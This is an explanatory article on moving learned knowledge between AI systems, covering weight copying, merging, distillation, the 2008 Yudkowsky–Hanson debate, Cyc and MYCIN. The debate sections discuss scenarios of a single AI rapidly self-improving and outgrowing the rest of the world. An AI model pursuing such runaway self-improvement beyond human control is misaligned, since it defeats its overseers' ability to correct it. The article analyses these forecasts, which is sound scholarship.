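# Sharing and transferring learned knowledge between AI systems

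## What it means to move learned knowledge from one AI system to another

Knowledge transfer between AI systems means putting what one system has learned into another, so that the second doesn't have to learn it again. There are many systems to draw on. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than two million trained models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them, as of June 2026. A trained model is a file, so anyone can copy it exactly and almost for free. Moving one particular ability from that file into a different system that already has its own abilities is harder, and how much harder depends on where in a system the knowledge is stored.

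### Facts and rules, or weights

In the older kind of AI system, people write the knowledge down as explicit facts and rules ("a whale is a mammal", "every mammal has lungs"). A knowledge base stores these, and a separate program reasons over them. Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022), in *Bridging Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic AI*, call such knowledge symbolic, which by their definition requires a set of symbols, a grammar for combining them, and a way to give meaning to both the symbols and their combinations.

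A neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, stores everything it has learned in numbers called weights, not in sentences. The first layer of the network takes numbers that stand for the input, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, and so on until the last layer gives the output. To set the weights, a training program shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

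A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has, their number and width, and how they connect. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input or a concept. "Paris" sets off one pattern and "Rome" another, and in a well-trained network the two are similar. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into units and gives each unit a number. The numbering is fairly arbitrary. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, point out that standard tokenizers often give unrelated numbers to "Apple" and to "apple" with a space before it. Treating such variants as one unit shrank a vocabulary of 128,000 units by 23%. Two models with different tokenizers therefore receive the same sentence as different inputs.

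Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a narrower task or body of data. Such training seems to have little effect on where the network stores facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, stored facts in almost the same places before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

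### Why a fact in a network has no address

Every item in a database has an address, such as a table, row and column, so a program can read, copy or delete one item without affecting the others. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) explained in *Distributed Representations* that the patterns stored in a neural network have no such addresses, because each connection helps to store many patterns at once.

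Storing a new item changes a very large number of weights very slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that training shifts 10,000 weights and each shift adds 0.001 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 10. For an unrelated question, roughly half of the shifts help and half hinder, so the score typically changes by only about 0.1 (the square root of 10,000, times 0.001). Old items that are unrelated to the new one therefore barely change, but related items do. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also becomes more likely to answer that gorillas do, because the two apes have similar representations. A database would need an extra rule for that inference. The same overlap means that nobody can cleanly remove the chimpanzee fact from the network.

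Later work has narrowed down where language models store facts but has not found an exact location. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which Meng and colleagues traced facts to blocks called MLPs in a language model's middle layers and changed individual facts by editing the weights there. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes this line of research as strong evidence that MLPs are a main place where facts are stored. But *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) reports accurate edits across many layers and modules, and if an edit works nearly anywhere, its success is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

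Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested more directly whether facts sit in specific layers, using two models of about eight billion weights each. To find the smallest set of layers that a fact needs, they gave a model a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", overwrote the activity in some layers with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and checked whether the answer was still "German". The sets averaged about six layers in one model and eight in the other, counting the input layer, and often skipped layers in between. For about 80% of the facts, a second, different set also worked. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", though they concede that the models may never use the backup sets in normal use.

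These findings are compatible, since MLPs may hold much of the factual content even if recalling any one fact takes several layers working together. Neither finding identifies a part of one network that another network could use unchanged.

The lack of a fixed address for each piece of knowledge in a network is also partly a design choice. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, added a lookup table to a language model. A fixed formula uses the last few units of text to determine which rows of the table the network reads. Their 27-billion-weight version scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 5 points higher on a test of reasoning than a model of equal size that used the same amount of computation. But fixed addresses alone don't make the rows transferable between models. The rows hold learned strings of numbers, which the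 network reads through weights that training adjusted alongside them. A second network without those weights could find the right row but couldn't use it.

### Five routes

Cai and colleagues count models as fused only if the resulting model runs without the ones it came from. This excludes groups of models that vote on an answer, and routers that send each question to whichever model suits it. The same test applies to transfer in general: knowledge has moved if the receiving system still performs with the source switched off. Developers can transfer knowledge in five ways, which differ in what passes between the systems.

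One AI system can pass knowledge to another by writing it down in symbols, as facts, rules or ordinary text. If the source is a network, the symbols must first be extracted. Magnini and colleagues describe extraction methods that produce logical rules imitating a trained network's behaviour. Injection methods then put rules into another network by penalising outputs that break them during training, building them into the architecture, or generating training examples from them. The two systems need nothing in common except the symbols, but they can transfer only knowledge that the symbols can express.

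Copying weights reproduces the trained network exactly. The architecture and tokenizer must be copied too, since the weights are useless without them. Developers often fine-tune the copy afterward. They can also copy only part of a network. In image recognition, Magnini and colleagues note, it is common to copy the layers nearest the input and retrain only the deeper ones. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so copying them takes no further help from the original developer.

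Averaging weights, also known as merging, combines several networks into one by arithmetic, without training on their original data. Stripped of refinements, the formula that Cai and colleagues give is

θ = θ₀ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …

where θ₀ stands for the weights of a shared starting network, each Δ for the change that one round of fine-tuning made to them, and each α for how much of that change to keep. With two fine-tuned networks and both α's at one half, the result is their plain average. The sum makes sense only if a given weight does the same job in every network, which is why Cai and colleagues suggest this route when the sources share an architecture, a starting point and a tokenizer.

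Translating knowledge means learning a mapping from one network's activity patterns to another's, so the two networks can be built differently. In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, a trained translation module converted a teacher network's pattern for a new concept, such as "apple", into the concept space of a student network. The student then had to judge whether images showed the concept. Over 100 rounds, the students were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, without any change to their weights. The translation therefore transferred some knowledge of the concepts, but not enough for the students to recognize them reliably.

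Translating and averaging overlap. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a spectrum from stitching, which leaves each network intact and trains a small piece to connect them, to methods that align the networks' representations and then blend their weights. *Transport and Merge* (2026) does some of both, because it blends weights across language models with different architectures. The simplest way to separate the two is by architecture, counting a method as averaging if it merges networks of the same design and as translating if it must first find a correspondence between two designs.

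Training on outputs, or distillation, doesn't require access to the source system's internals. The receiver, called the student, is trained to reproduce the answers that the source, called the teacher, gives to questions. Where they are available, the student can instead train on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next unit of text. This works across architectures and on models that their owners keep closed. Cai and colleagues warn that the student may also pick up the teacher's errors, bad reasoning and habits of style.

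Sharing raw data and publishing a training method both differ from transferring learned knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a spectrum of release that treats weights, code and training data as separate items. A laboratory that receives another's data still has to train a model on it. A laboratory that reads another's training recipe avoids the trial and error of developing one, but still has to run the training. Distillation differs from sharing raw data, although it also transfers text, because the teacher model produces that text only after it has been trained.

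### Three tests

Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems*, set conditions for a successful transfer. The student system should stop making the errors that the teacher system can correct, it should keep its existing skills, and its operators should be able to undo the change. The transfer should also require no retraining and little computing. In their trial, the teacher was a pedestrian-detection network with about 725,000 weights, which had taken about 16 hours to train, and the student was a much simpler detector with 2,016 weights. The method adds small linear units that catch the student's mistakes and leaves the rest of the detector unchanged.

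Leaving aside undoing, their conditions can be reduced to fidelity, retention and saving. Fidelity is whether the receiver gains the ability, which can be measured as its score on the task divided by the source's. Retention is whether the receiver keeps its earlier abilities, measured as its score on its old tasks after the transfer divided by its score before. Both need checking one ability at a time because, as Cai and colleagues stress, a good average can hide the complete loss of one skill.

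Saving asks whether the transfer beats learning again:

saving = 1 − (transfer cost + remaining training cost) / re-learning cost

Transfer cost covers producing whatever passes between the systems and putting it in place. Remaining training cost covers any training the receiver still needs afterwards. Re-learning cost is the receiver's cost of reaching the same ability from data, without the transfer. A saving of 1 means the first two costs were zero, 0 means they added up to the re-learning cost, and a negative number means they exceeded it.

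Two ways of transferring knowledge can produce similar ability while requiring very different amounts of computation. Cai and colleagues cite an experiment that combined expert models from five domains. Two methods that do arithmetic on weights averaged 61.00 and 60.99 points, and a method that trains on outputs averaged 60.46. The method that trains on outputs used 967.9 GPU-hours of training. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors used for AI training.

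The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the tests can give different results. One network reads handwritten forms and scores 90 on a test of that skill. A hospital owns another network, which summarises typed notes and scores 80 on a test of summarising. Both were fine-tuned from the same original model. The hospital wants its network to read handwriting as well.

| Route (invented numbers) | Handwriting score (source: 90) | Summary score (before: 80) | Transfer + remaining training, GPU-hours | Re-learning cost, GPU-hours | Saving |
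|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the source over the receiver | 90 | 40 | 5 + 0 | 1,000 | 0.995 |
| Average the two networks | 72 | 76 | 20 + 0 | 400 | 0.95 |
| Train the receiver on the source's outputs | 90 | 76 | 700 + 550 | 1,000 | −0.25 |

Copying gives a fidelity of 100% and a retention of 50%, because the hospital has in effect replaced its network with the other one. Averaging gives 80% and 95%. Its saving is large, but it is measured against the 400 GPU-hours needed to reach 72 points from data, not the number needed to reach 90. Training on outputs gives 100% and 95%, the best pair in the table, but it takes 1,250 GPU-hours, compared with 1,000 for learning the skill directly from data. This can happen when the source is large and takes a lot of compute to run and the skill is not very hard to learn directly.

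The saving from this route is negative here, but it can change with the circumstances. If ten hospitals share the same set of outputs, each accounts for 70 of the 700 GPU-hours, the total per hospital falls to 620, and the saving rises to 0.38. The resources needed for re-learning also have no upper limit, because they should include whatever it takes to obtain the data. If nobody will share any handwritten forms, almost any transfer that works is worthwhile.

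### Two questions about the future

Forecasters have been interested in sharing between AI systems since 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether AI projects could trade what their systems had learned. They want to know whether sharing would speed up the whole field, because no project would have to repeat learning that another had already done, and whether it would shrink the leader's advantage. Either effect could occur without the other. Followers that copy the leader may catch up without speeding up the most advanced work. A leader that uses everyone else's results and keeps its own private may speed up and pull further ahead.

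*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. Developers of open-weight models could stay that close by copying what the proprietary systems had learned or by learning the same things independently, so the size of the gap doesn't show which they did.

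## The 2008 argument that learned knowledge stays inside one project

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson used Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, to debate how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself from weak to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours, which he called "foom". Most critics doubted that it could happen so fast. Hanson granted that an economy run by machines could grow very fast, but he doubted that one system could outgrow the rest of the world by itself. He put the chance of that below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

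Much of this depends on sharing. A project whose advances don't spread to the others can use each one to make the next.

Yudkowsky described what he thought Hanson expected, but warned that he might be attacking a position Hanson didn't hold. In this picture, many AIs each excel in their own field, but none is as capable overall as a human. They trade knowledge and even skills, and they and their owners form a fast-growing economy. Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists would exist. A human biologist uses many cooperating parts of the brain, so an AI that could replace a biologist could probably learn other jobs too. He compared a world of specialist AIs to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

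### Six steps from apples to locality

Yudkowsky's case against trade is in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, which he posted on 3 December 2008. He separates raw data from cognitive content, his term for what a system has already worked out by learning. The argument has six steps:

1. In 2008 nobody could buy learned content off the shelf and plug it into a new AI. Chess programmers could get databases of past games, but those are data, and a program still had to do its own learning.
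2. Two AIs that learn separately keep what they learn in private forms, even if they run the same code. Suppose both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, and their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language".
3. Different architectures make this worse. Yudkowsky had seen the range of designs at conferences on general AI, and he thought that getting any two of them to exchange plain facts would take an immense amount of work, never mind learned content.
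4. Learning again is an easy alternative. The cheaper computing gets, the easier it is to share the data and let each system learn for itself.
5. Improvements to an AI's code meet the same barrier, because a change that suits one program is hard to sell to the owner of a program with a different design.
6. So the improvements an AI makes to itself, and whatever it builds on them, stay inside the project.

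A toy example shows why running identical code doesn't let one AI use what another has learned about apples. Suppose each AI has two units that respond to objects. In the first AI, an apple switches on unit 1 and a chair switches on unit 2. In the second AI, the units are swapped. The first AI then learns that apples are edible and stores this as a weight of 1 from unit 1 to an "edible" output and a weight of 0 from unit 2. If someone copies those two weights into the second AI, it labels chairs as edible, because its unit 1 responds to chairs.

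Yudkowsky also pointed out that if both AIs look at the same apple at the same moment, they can work out which units correspond and start building a common language. One shared apple is enough to match two units, but a real network has a huge number of units with overlapping patterns and would need many shared examples. The barrier is therefore the difficulty of finding the correspondence. The argument is about combining what two systems learned separately. Copying a whole AI after it has learned about apples avoids the problem, because the copy keeps the original's units as well as its weights.

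Whether anyone would pay for the translation depends on what it would cost to learn the knowledge again. If translating some body of knowledge takes $100,000 of engineers' time and learning it from data takes $1 million of computing, translation saves 90%. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, translation saves nothing, and after another tenfold drop it costs ten times as much as learning.

This reasoning works for a fixed ability, but the most advanced systems kept needing more computing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate on the discussion site LessWrong, says that the computing spent on machine-learning runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, which is an increase of about 65,000 times. Even if a dollar had bought twice as much computing every eighteen months, the cost of a run would have grown about 1,600 times. Yudkowsky had expected AI to need little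 hardware, and he guessed that a 2008 desktop could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. Old abilities did become cheap to relearn, but the newest ones, which a rival would most like to get by transfer, became very expensive.

### Exceptions, and the people left out

Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions to the argument. He could imagine AIs from the same code lineage trading content if their designers had built them to, and he thought the need for translation was less likely to stop superintelligences from trading it. He also thought abstract insights were easier to transfer than content. A new general algorithm for a task that many minds perform might be well worth selling, though he noted that only a few AI algorithms had been widely adopted at the time.

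He doubted that these exceptions would apply early enough to matter. He expected growing sophistication to make sharing harder before making it easier. To trade improvements to their code, AIs would need to understand what the improvements were for and how to build them in. AIs that can do that can do AI research, so they could already be improving themselves. Trade could prevent a local takeoff only if many such AIs existed before any one of them had taken off.

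The argument relies heavily on the state of the field in 2008. Yudkowsky said so, and put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the future would be different. That is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but the conclusion would lose much of its support if people began to buy and sell learned content.

He then supposed that he was wrong and that most of what drove each AI came from outside it. Humans would still be in trouble, he argued, because they couldn't take part in the exchange. Nobody can install a code improvement in a biological brain. Even uploads, which are human brains scanned and run as software, would be very hard to upgrade because the brain wasn't designed for it. Humans would be like a country "that no one can invest in" and that can't adopt new technology.

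Economists usually answer worries of this kind with the law of comparative advantage, which implies that even the less productive party has something worth trading. Yudkowsky replied that the law ignores the work of training a trading partner, supervising it and checking its results. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person wouldn't spend what feels to it like a year explaining an idea, only to get back a slow and probably wrong answer. So his worry about humans doesn't depend on the locality argument, which concerns only how the gains would spread among AI projects.

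### Hanson on standards and on starting from scratch

Hanson answered on 6 December in a post called *Shared AI Wins*. He first addressed the variety of AI designs. New technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms, he wrote, giving steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes as examples. People then learn what works, and a popular design becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Those who keep to odd standards tend to be marginalized. He attributed the designs at AI conferences to "visionaries" who routinely take incompatible approaches, and said that commercial software developers try much harder to match standards and share sources.

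He later added that academics in particular shared so little because a small change to a large project is hard to publish, so universities discourage the big team efforts that would combine a lot of content. On this account, the isolation that Yudkowsky saw came from researchers' incentives and was weak evidence about AI as an industry.

Hanson was right about convergence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* observes that AI has settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. But convergence only removes the barrier between different architectures. The two AIs that see the apple already run the same code, so a common architecture can't be enough to let them trade what they learn. A software standard such as a file format defines what each field means for every program. Two networks of the same design have weights in the same places, but the design doesn't determine what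 those weights represent.

Hanson also rejected the idea that a project could relearn everything by itself. He thought it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would produce human-level intelligence. He argued that nobody could build a working cell, ecosystem or developed economy that way either, because these need a lot of good content as well as a good structure. In his view, loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough standards to accumulate improvements.

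Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson said it does, but that it also inherits a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it things. By "content" he meant anything inside an architecture that helps it focus attention well, not only facts such as the capital of France.

Hanson's notion of content is much wider than Yudkowsky's. It includes whatever a newcomer can inherit from predecessors, in nearly any form. Yudkowsky's cognitive content is the finished product of one system's learning, in a form that another system can use without learning it again. The two men kept using similar words for these different ideas, which caused a good part of their later dispute.

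### The quarrel over Cyc

Hanson's example of shareable AI content was Cyc, a very large knowledge base of common-sense facts that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his team had been entering by hand. In another post, *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson praised its size and integration and said that if knowing a lot matters as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations. That knowledge would have been the kind of off-the-shelf content that Yudkowsky said didn't exist.

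Yudkowsky answered that Cyc held almost no knowledge to import. He proposed testing an AI by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would play exactly as before. Cyc could perhaps still count and check simple sets of axioms, but the rest of what it seemed to know, which he called "fake knowledge", depended on a human reader who recognised the words.

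Hanson objected that people would fail the test too. If someone replaced every word you speak or hear with a random string, you could no longer hold a conversation, but nobody would conclude that you had never known anything. Yudkowsky argued that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs that read "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in order, but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that computers already did plenty of things that chimpanzees can't learn. He thought nobody knew yet whether answering encyclopedia questions was a good weak ability to begin with.

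Hanson seems to have had the stronger argument about the test. Language models also begin with arbitrary numbers for words, and they learn nearly everything from how people use those words in text. If someone scrambled the words after training, the models would fail as badly as a person would. But Yudkowsky was right about Cyc itself. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Hanson had also expected AIs that could use Cyc to come well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, but the reverse happened.

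Cyc's failure to become a common store for AI projects is weaker evidence about sharing than it may seem. Yudkowsky's complaint was that its contents were worthless, and projects have no reason to adopt worthless knowledge, however easy it is to share.

### From "cannot share" to "will not share"

The two met in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which share genes internally but otherwise evolve separately. He said that projects imported published software libraries but wrote most of their own code and used little content from one another. He argued that a project limited to published work and its own code would be at far less of a disadvantage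 than a country that cut itself off from world trade.

Both men accepted most of the history behind the comparison. Humans displaced their nearest relatives, Hanson argued, because other species could neither copy human culture nor benefit much from it. In later transitions, latecomers could copy. He estimated that farming spread about half through farmers taking over territory and half through their neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. In 2008 he wrote that he would expect worldwide growth unless the barriers between AI projects turned out to be more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees than those between early farmers and their neighbours. The dispute about locality is largely about where AI projects fall between these two cases.

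At Jane Street, Hanson thought AI systems were closer to the products of an established industry than to early prototypes. The first people to build cars didn't have to fit them to roads and filling stations, but once there was an industry, companies had to make their products work with one another's. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that really worked to be a one-of-a-kind prototype from a single research project, though the project might well use other people's published insights.

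Hanson and Yudkowsky then spent much of the evening on a different obstacle, that owners may refuse to share. Hanson said that secrets leak in every industry. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that its employees will carry ideas to other firms, and accepts this because ideas also come in. Yudkowsky called that a weaker form of publication. He knew of no group of firms that traded innovations among themselves while keeping them from everyone else, and he invited the traders in the room to correct him. He added that determined organisations can keep secrets, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. The audience laughed when he said that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish.

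Secrecy would also keep learned knowledge inside one project, but the evidence for this is different from the evidence for the apple argument. Even a perfect method of translating between networks would not help a follower who can't get access to the leader's network. A thief could always run a stolen system as it is, but would gain little else without a way to combine it with what he already has.

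Hanson thought that leaks would be enough because there would be many advances. If a team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty that it lacks, so its overall lead stays small. A single insight that mattered more than all the others could put one team far ahead. A man in the audience suggested that one key idea might leak more easily than a vast database of linked knowledge. This is awkward for Hanson because he held that the vast body of content matters most. His reply returned to the number of insights and did not address the problem. Neural networks have since strengthened his argument, because one leaked file contains all of that content.

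Yudkowsky also described how a lone AI could get content without trading for it, by downloading what it wanted from the internet, already "stored in a form where it can understand it". His argument could therefore hold even if human knowledge was useful to the AI, as long as knowledge flowed mostly one way, with the AI reading what others had published while its own improvements stayed inside the project.

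The audience voted before and after the debate. Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33, so 20 fewer people chose a side in the second vote.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the Google laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days it was better than any human. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because the program used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries and played better as a result. He understood Hanson to believe that a single laboratory shouldn't be able to get far ahead, because fitting an AI to any domain should take components from many companies, but AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that.

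Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence. He had always accepted that narrow tools could make fast progress without much content, and he grouped AlphaGo Zero with sorting methods and linear regression as simple general tools that beat people at particular tasks. He expected that a system as broad as the whole economy would need complicated combinations of such tools, and finding one more tool didn't show otherwise.

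Go is also close to the best case for learning everything from scratch. A program can generate as many practice games as it can play, and the winner is always clear, so there is little reason to import knowledge learned elsewhere. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system of this kind, though he pointed out that humans had still taken centuries to learn it. Most useful skills don't come with such a supply of practice data. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started from human games, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that general systems such as GPT-4 train on a significant fraction of everything humans have written.

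Yudkowsky himself mentioned that AlphaGo Zero also used existing ideas such as ResNets, a published network design. This fits his 2008 distinction rather well, since the project borrowed an insight but no learned content. It fits poorly with the picture of AI projects as species that share nothing with one another.

### Scoring the prediction

The 2023 review judges each prediction in the debate by whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. It favors Yudkowsky on Cyc and calls Hanson "the clear winner" on the trading of cognitive content. Developers routinely use the internal representations of one trained network for other tasks, and they adapt language models to handle images. They can also average the weights of two image generators that were fine-tuned differently and get a sensible result. The review acknowledges that humans transfer this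 content between AIs, which don't trade it among themselves.

Several commenters on the review wanted to score the same prediction the other way. One said that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed nearly impossible, except by training one on the other's outputs. Another thought that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, as one would expect if Yudkowsky were right. A defender of the review answered that averaging works for language models if they share a starting point and the early part of their training. The first critic replied that this condition rules out the vast majority of pairs. Someone else suggested that there was little demand for exchanging knowledge, since most language models learn from much the same text and would gain little from it.

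These readers hardly disagreed about what engineers could do. They disagreed about which of it Yudkowsky had ruled out, and the 2008 posts allow more than one answer:

| Practice | On Yudkowsky's terms | On Hanson's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model on human writing | Sharing data and learning alone, as he expected | Inheriting human content, as he expected |
| Downloading a trained network and fine-tuning it | Buying learned content off the shelf, which he said nobody did | Building on shared content |
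| Averaging two fine-tuned copies of one network | Close to his exception for a single code lineage, though nobody designed the copies for it | Sharing through a common standard |
| Adopting a published improvement to the transformer | An abstract insight, which he thought more tradeable | Projects improving one another |
| Combining what two separately trained networks know | The apple case, which he thought hard | What shared standards should make easier |

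The downloading and fine-tuning of models is the clearest evidence against Yudkowsky's view. His argument began from the absence of a market in learned content, and an enormous one now exists. Training on human writing doesn't settle the dispute, because each man can describe it as what he predicted. The transformer is also inconclusive to some extent. The review counts its spread against Yudkowsky's claim that code improvements stay local, and says he had later softened that claim himself because chess programs had gained from shared techniques. But human researchers who understood the transformer extended it from text to speech and images, and his claim concerned AIs that couldn't yet do such research.

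A later reader of the review took a harsher view of both men, writing that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time". That's fair for the rows where both can claim success, but less so for the last row, where an experiment could show one of them to be wrong. One of the 2023 commenters more or less described that experiment. Researchers would train one language model on text that mentions a certain fact but not another, train a second on text with only the other fact, and then try to give each model the fact it lacks. The commenter doubted that anyone could do this easily. But if a fact is short enough to put in a sentence, researchers could write the sentence down and have the other model read it.

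## Knowledge written down as databases or as notes for other models

A payroll program contains a lot of knowledge about tax, but it is mixed in with the instructions for calculating wages. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) pointed out in *Expert Systems* that programmers would have to recode the program before it could also give tax advice. Knowledge bases were meant to avoid this by making one system's knowledge, such as its tax rules, available to any other system that could read it.

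### MYCIN's rules as teaching material

The medical program MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, was an early test of that promise. It asked a doctor questions about a patient, worked out which bacteria were probably causing an infection, and recommended drugs. Its knowledge was a set of if-then rules that the team had written with medical experts. Rule 543, for example, covers patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking corticosteroids, when there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause. It assigns a certainty of 0.4 to E. coli as the cause and 0.2 to Klebsiella.

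MYCIN could also show its reasoning. If the doctor asked why it needed a piece of information, it displayed the rule that used the information, then the rule that used that rule's conclusion, and so on up to the question of what was causing the infection. The rules seemed ready to use for teaching, so William Clancey built GUIDON, a program that tutored medical students from them.

MYCIN's rules could teach much less than Clancey had expected because, as he recounts in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, they mostly left out the experts' reasons. For example, one rule stops MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason, which the rule leaves out, is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN can apply the rule without this reason, but a student who has only memorised the age limit can't tell whether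 the same caution applies to a related drug.

Some of the missing knowledge was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. In rule 543, MYCIN establishes that the infection is meningitis before it considers whether the cause is bacterial. That order is a strategy for narrowing down the problem, though nothing in the rules marks it as one. The order in which MYCIN tried the rules, however, depended only on when someone had entered them. A student watching the program would see both orders and couldn't tell which one reflected a strategy.

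Other conditions were there for convenience. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition let the program skip the question about alcoholism for children, who were assumed not to be alcoholics. GUIDON couldn't tell a student that the age has no medical meaning here. The knowledge base also didn't include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium.

MYCIN made good diagnoses despite these flaws, which were hard to repair. When the researchers asked doctors to justify rules that the doctors believed and used, they often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey thought that experts leave out the intermediate steps because those steps are the same from one patient to the next. He also considered rewriting the rules to follow the way an infection develops, from when an organism enters the body to when symptoms appear. But doctors can't observe many of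 those stages and usually infer them after the diagnosis. He concluded that it might be difficult or impossible for one set of rules to both reach a diagnosis quickly and model the disease.

*NEOMYCIN* describes how the researchers reorganised and extended MYCIN's knowledge base for the next version of the tutor. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that he had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By then he thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

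### The interaction problem

*Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Reasoning* (1987) is the usual reference for the general form of this difficulty, which Bylander and Chandrasekaran called the interaction problem. How people write knowledge down depends on what they intend to do with it and on how the program using it will reason.

A mechanic's fault-finding program, for example, might contain the rule "if the headlights are dim, suspect the battery, certainty 0.7". An engineer choosing a battery for a new car relies on the same physics but needs a different statement, such as "the battery must supply at least the current that the starter and the lamps draw together". Nobody can work out the size of a battery from the mechanic's rule. The 0.7 may reflect how often worn batteries turn up in garages and how cheap they are to check, rather than a fact about batteries themselves.

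MYCIN's numbers had the same defect. According to Clancey, the certainties in its causal rules generally combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a disease when choosing treatment. A program that took the 0.4 for E. coli as a probability would therefore be wrong, and it could not detect the mistake from the rule alone.

In *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems*, Chandrasekaran objected that the rule languages of the time applied the same strategy to designing a car as to diagnosing a fault in one. He proposed building systems from a small number of standard tasks, such as sorting a case into a hierarchy of categories or choosing and refining a plan. Each task would have its own forms of knowledge and its own way of reasoning. This should make it easier to share knowledge between systems that do the same task in the same way, but it means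 giving up the goal of letting any program use any body of facts.

A group working on air campaign planning ran into the same trade-off a decade later. They wrote an ontology (an agreed list of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate) for several planning programs to share. *Practical Experiences in Trading Off Ontology Usability and Reusability* (1999) reports that it was hard to make the ontology suit any one program well and still suit several.

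### Cyc and the attempt at a common language

Common sense looked like the best candidate for knowledge that isn't tied to one task, because nearly every task needs some of it. This was the idea behind Cyc, the hand-built knowledge base that Lenat began in 1984 and whose worth Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed in 2008. Lenat wanted to write down enough of what everybody knows for the system to learn the rest by reading ordinary text. Cyc's entries include the rules that nothing is its own biological mother and that only a female animal can be a biological mother. A program can use the second rule to reject the claim that a number is somebody's mother.

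Work on Cyc went on for about forty years. Rough outside estimates are that it produced some 30 million statements, took around 2,000 person-years and cost around $200 million. Cyc never became able to learn on its own by reading. Cycorp, Lenat's company, sold it for specialised commercial uses.

Others made little use of Cyc's most general layer, although it was free. Anyone could use Cycorp's *Upper CYC Ontology* (1997), even in commercial products, as long as they acknowledged the company. Cycorp later offered a larger free version, OpenCyc, but withdrew it in 2017.

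In the early 1990s, the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a group of mostly American researchers with government funding, instead accepted that projects would keep their own systems and tried to give them a common language for exchanging knowledge. Without a common language, ten systems that all exchange knowledge with each other need 90 translators, one in each direction for each pair. With one, each system needs only a translator into the common language and a translator out of it, for a total of 20. For n systems, the number falls from n(n − 1) to 2n.

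The group's language was the Knowledge Interchange Format, or KIF, which is a way of typing formal logic. In KIF, the statement that every mammal has lungs looks like this:

(forall (?x) (=> (mammal ?x) (has-lungs ?x)))

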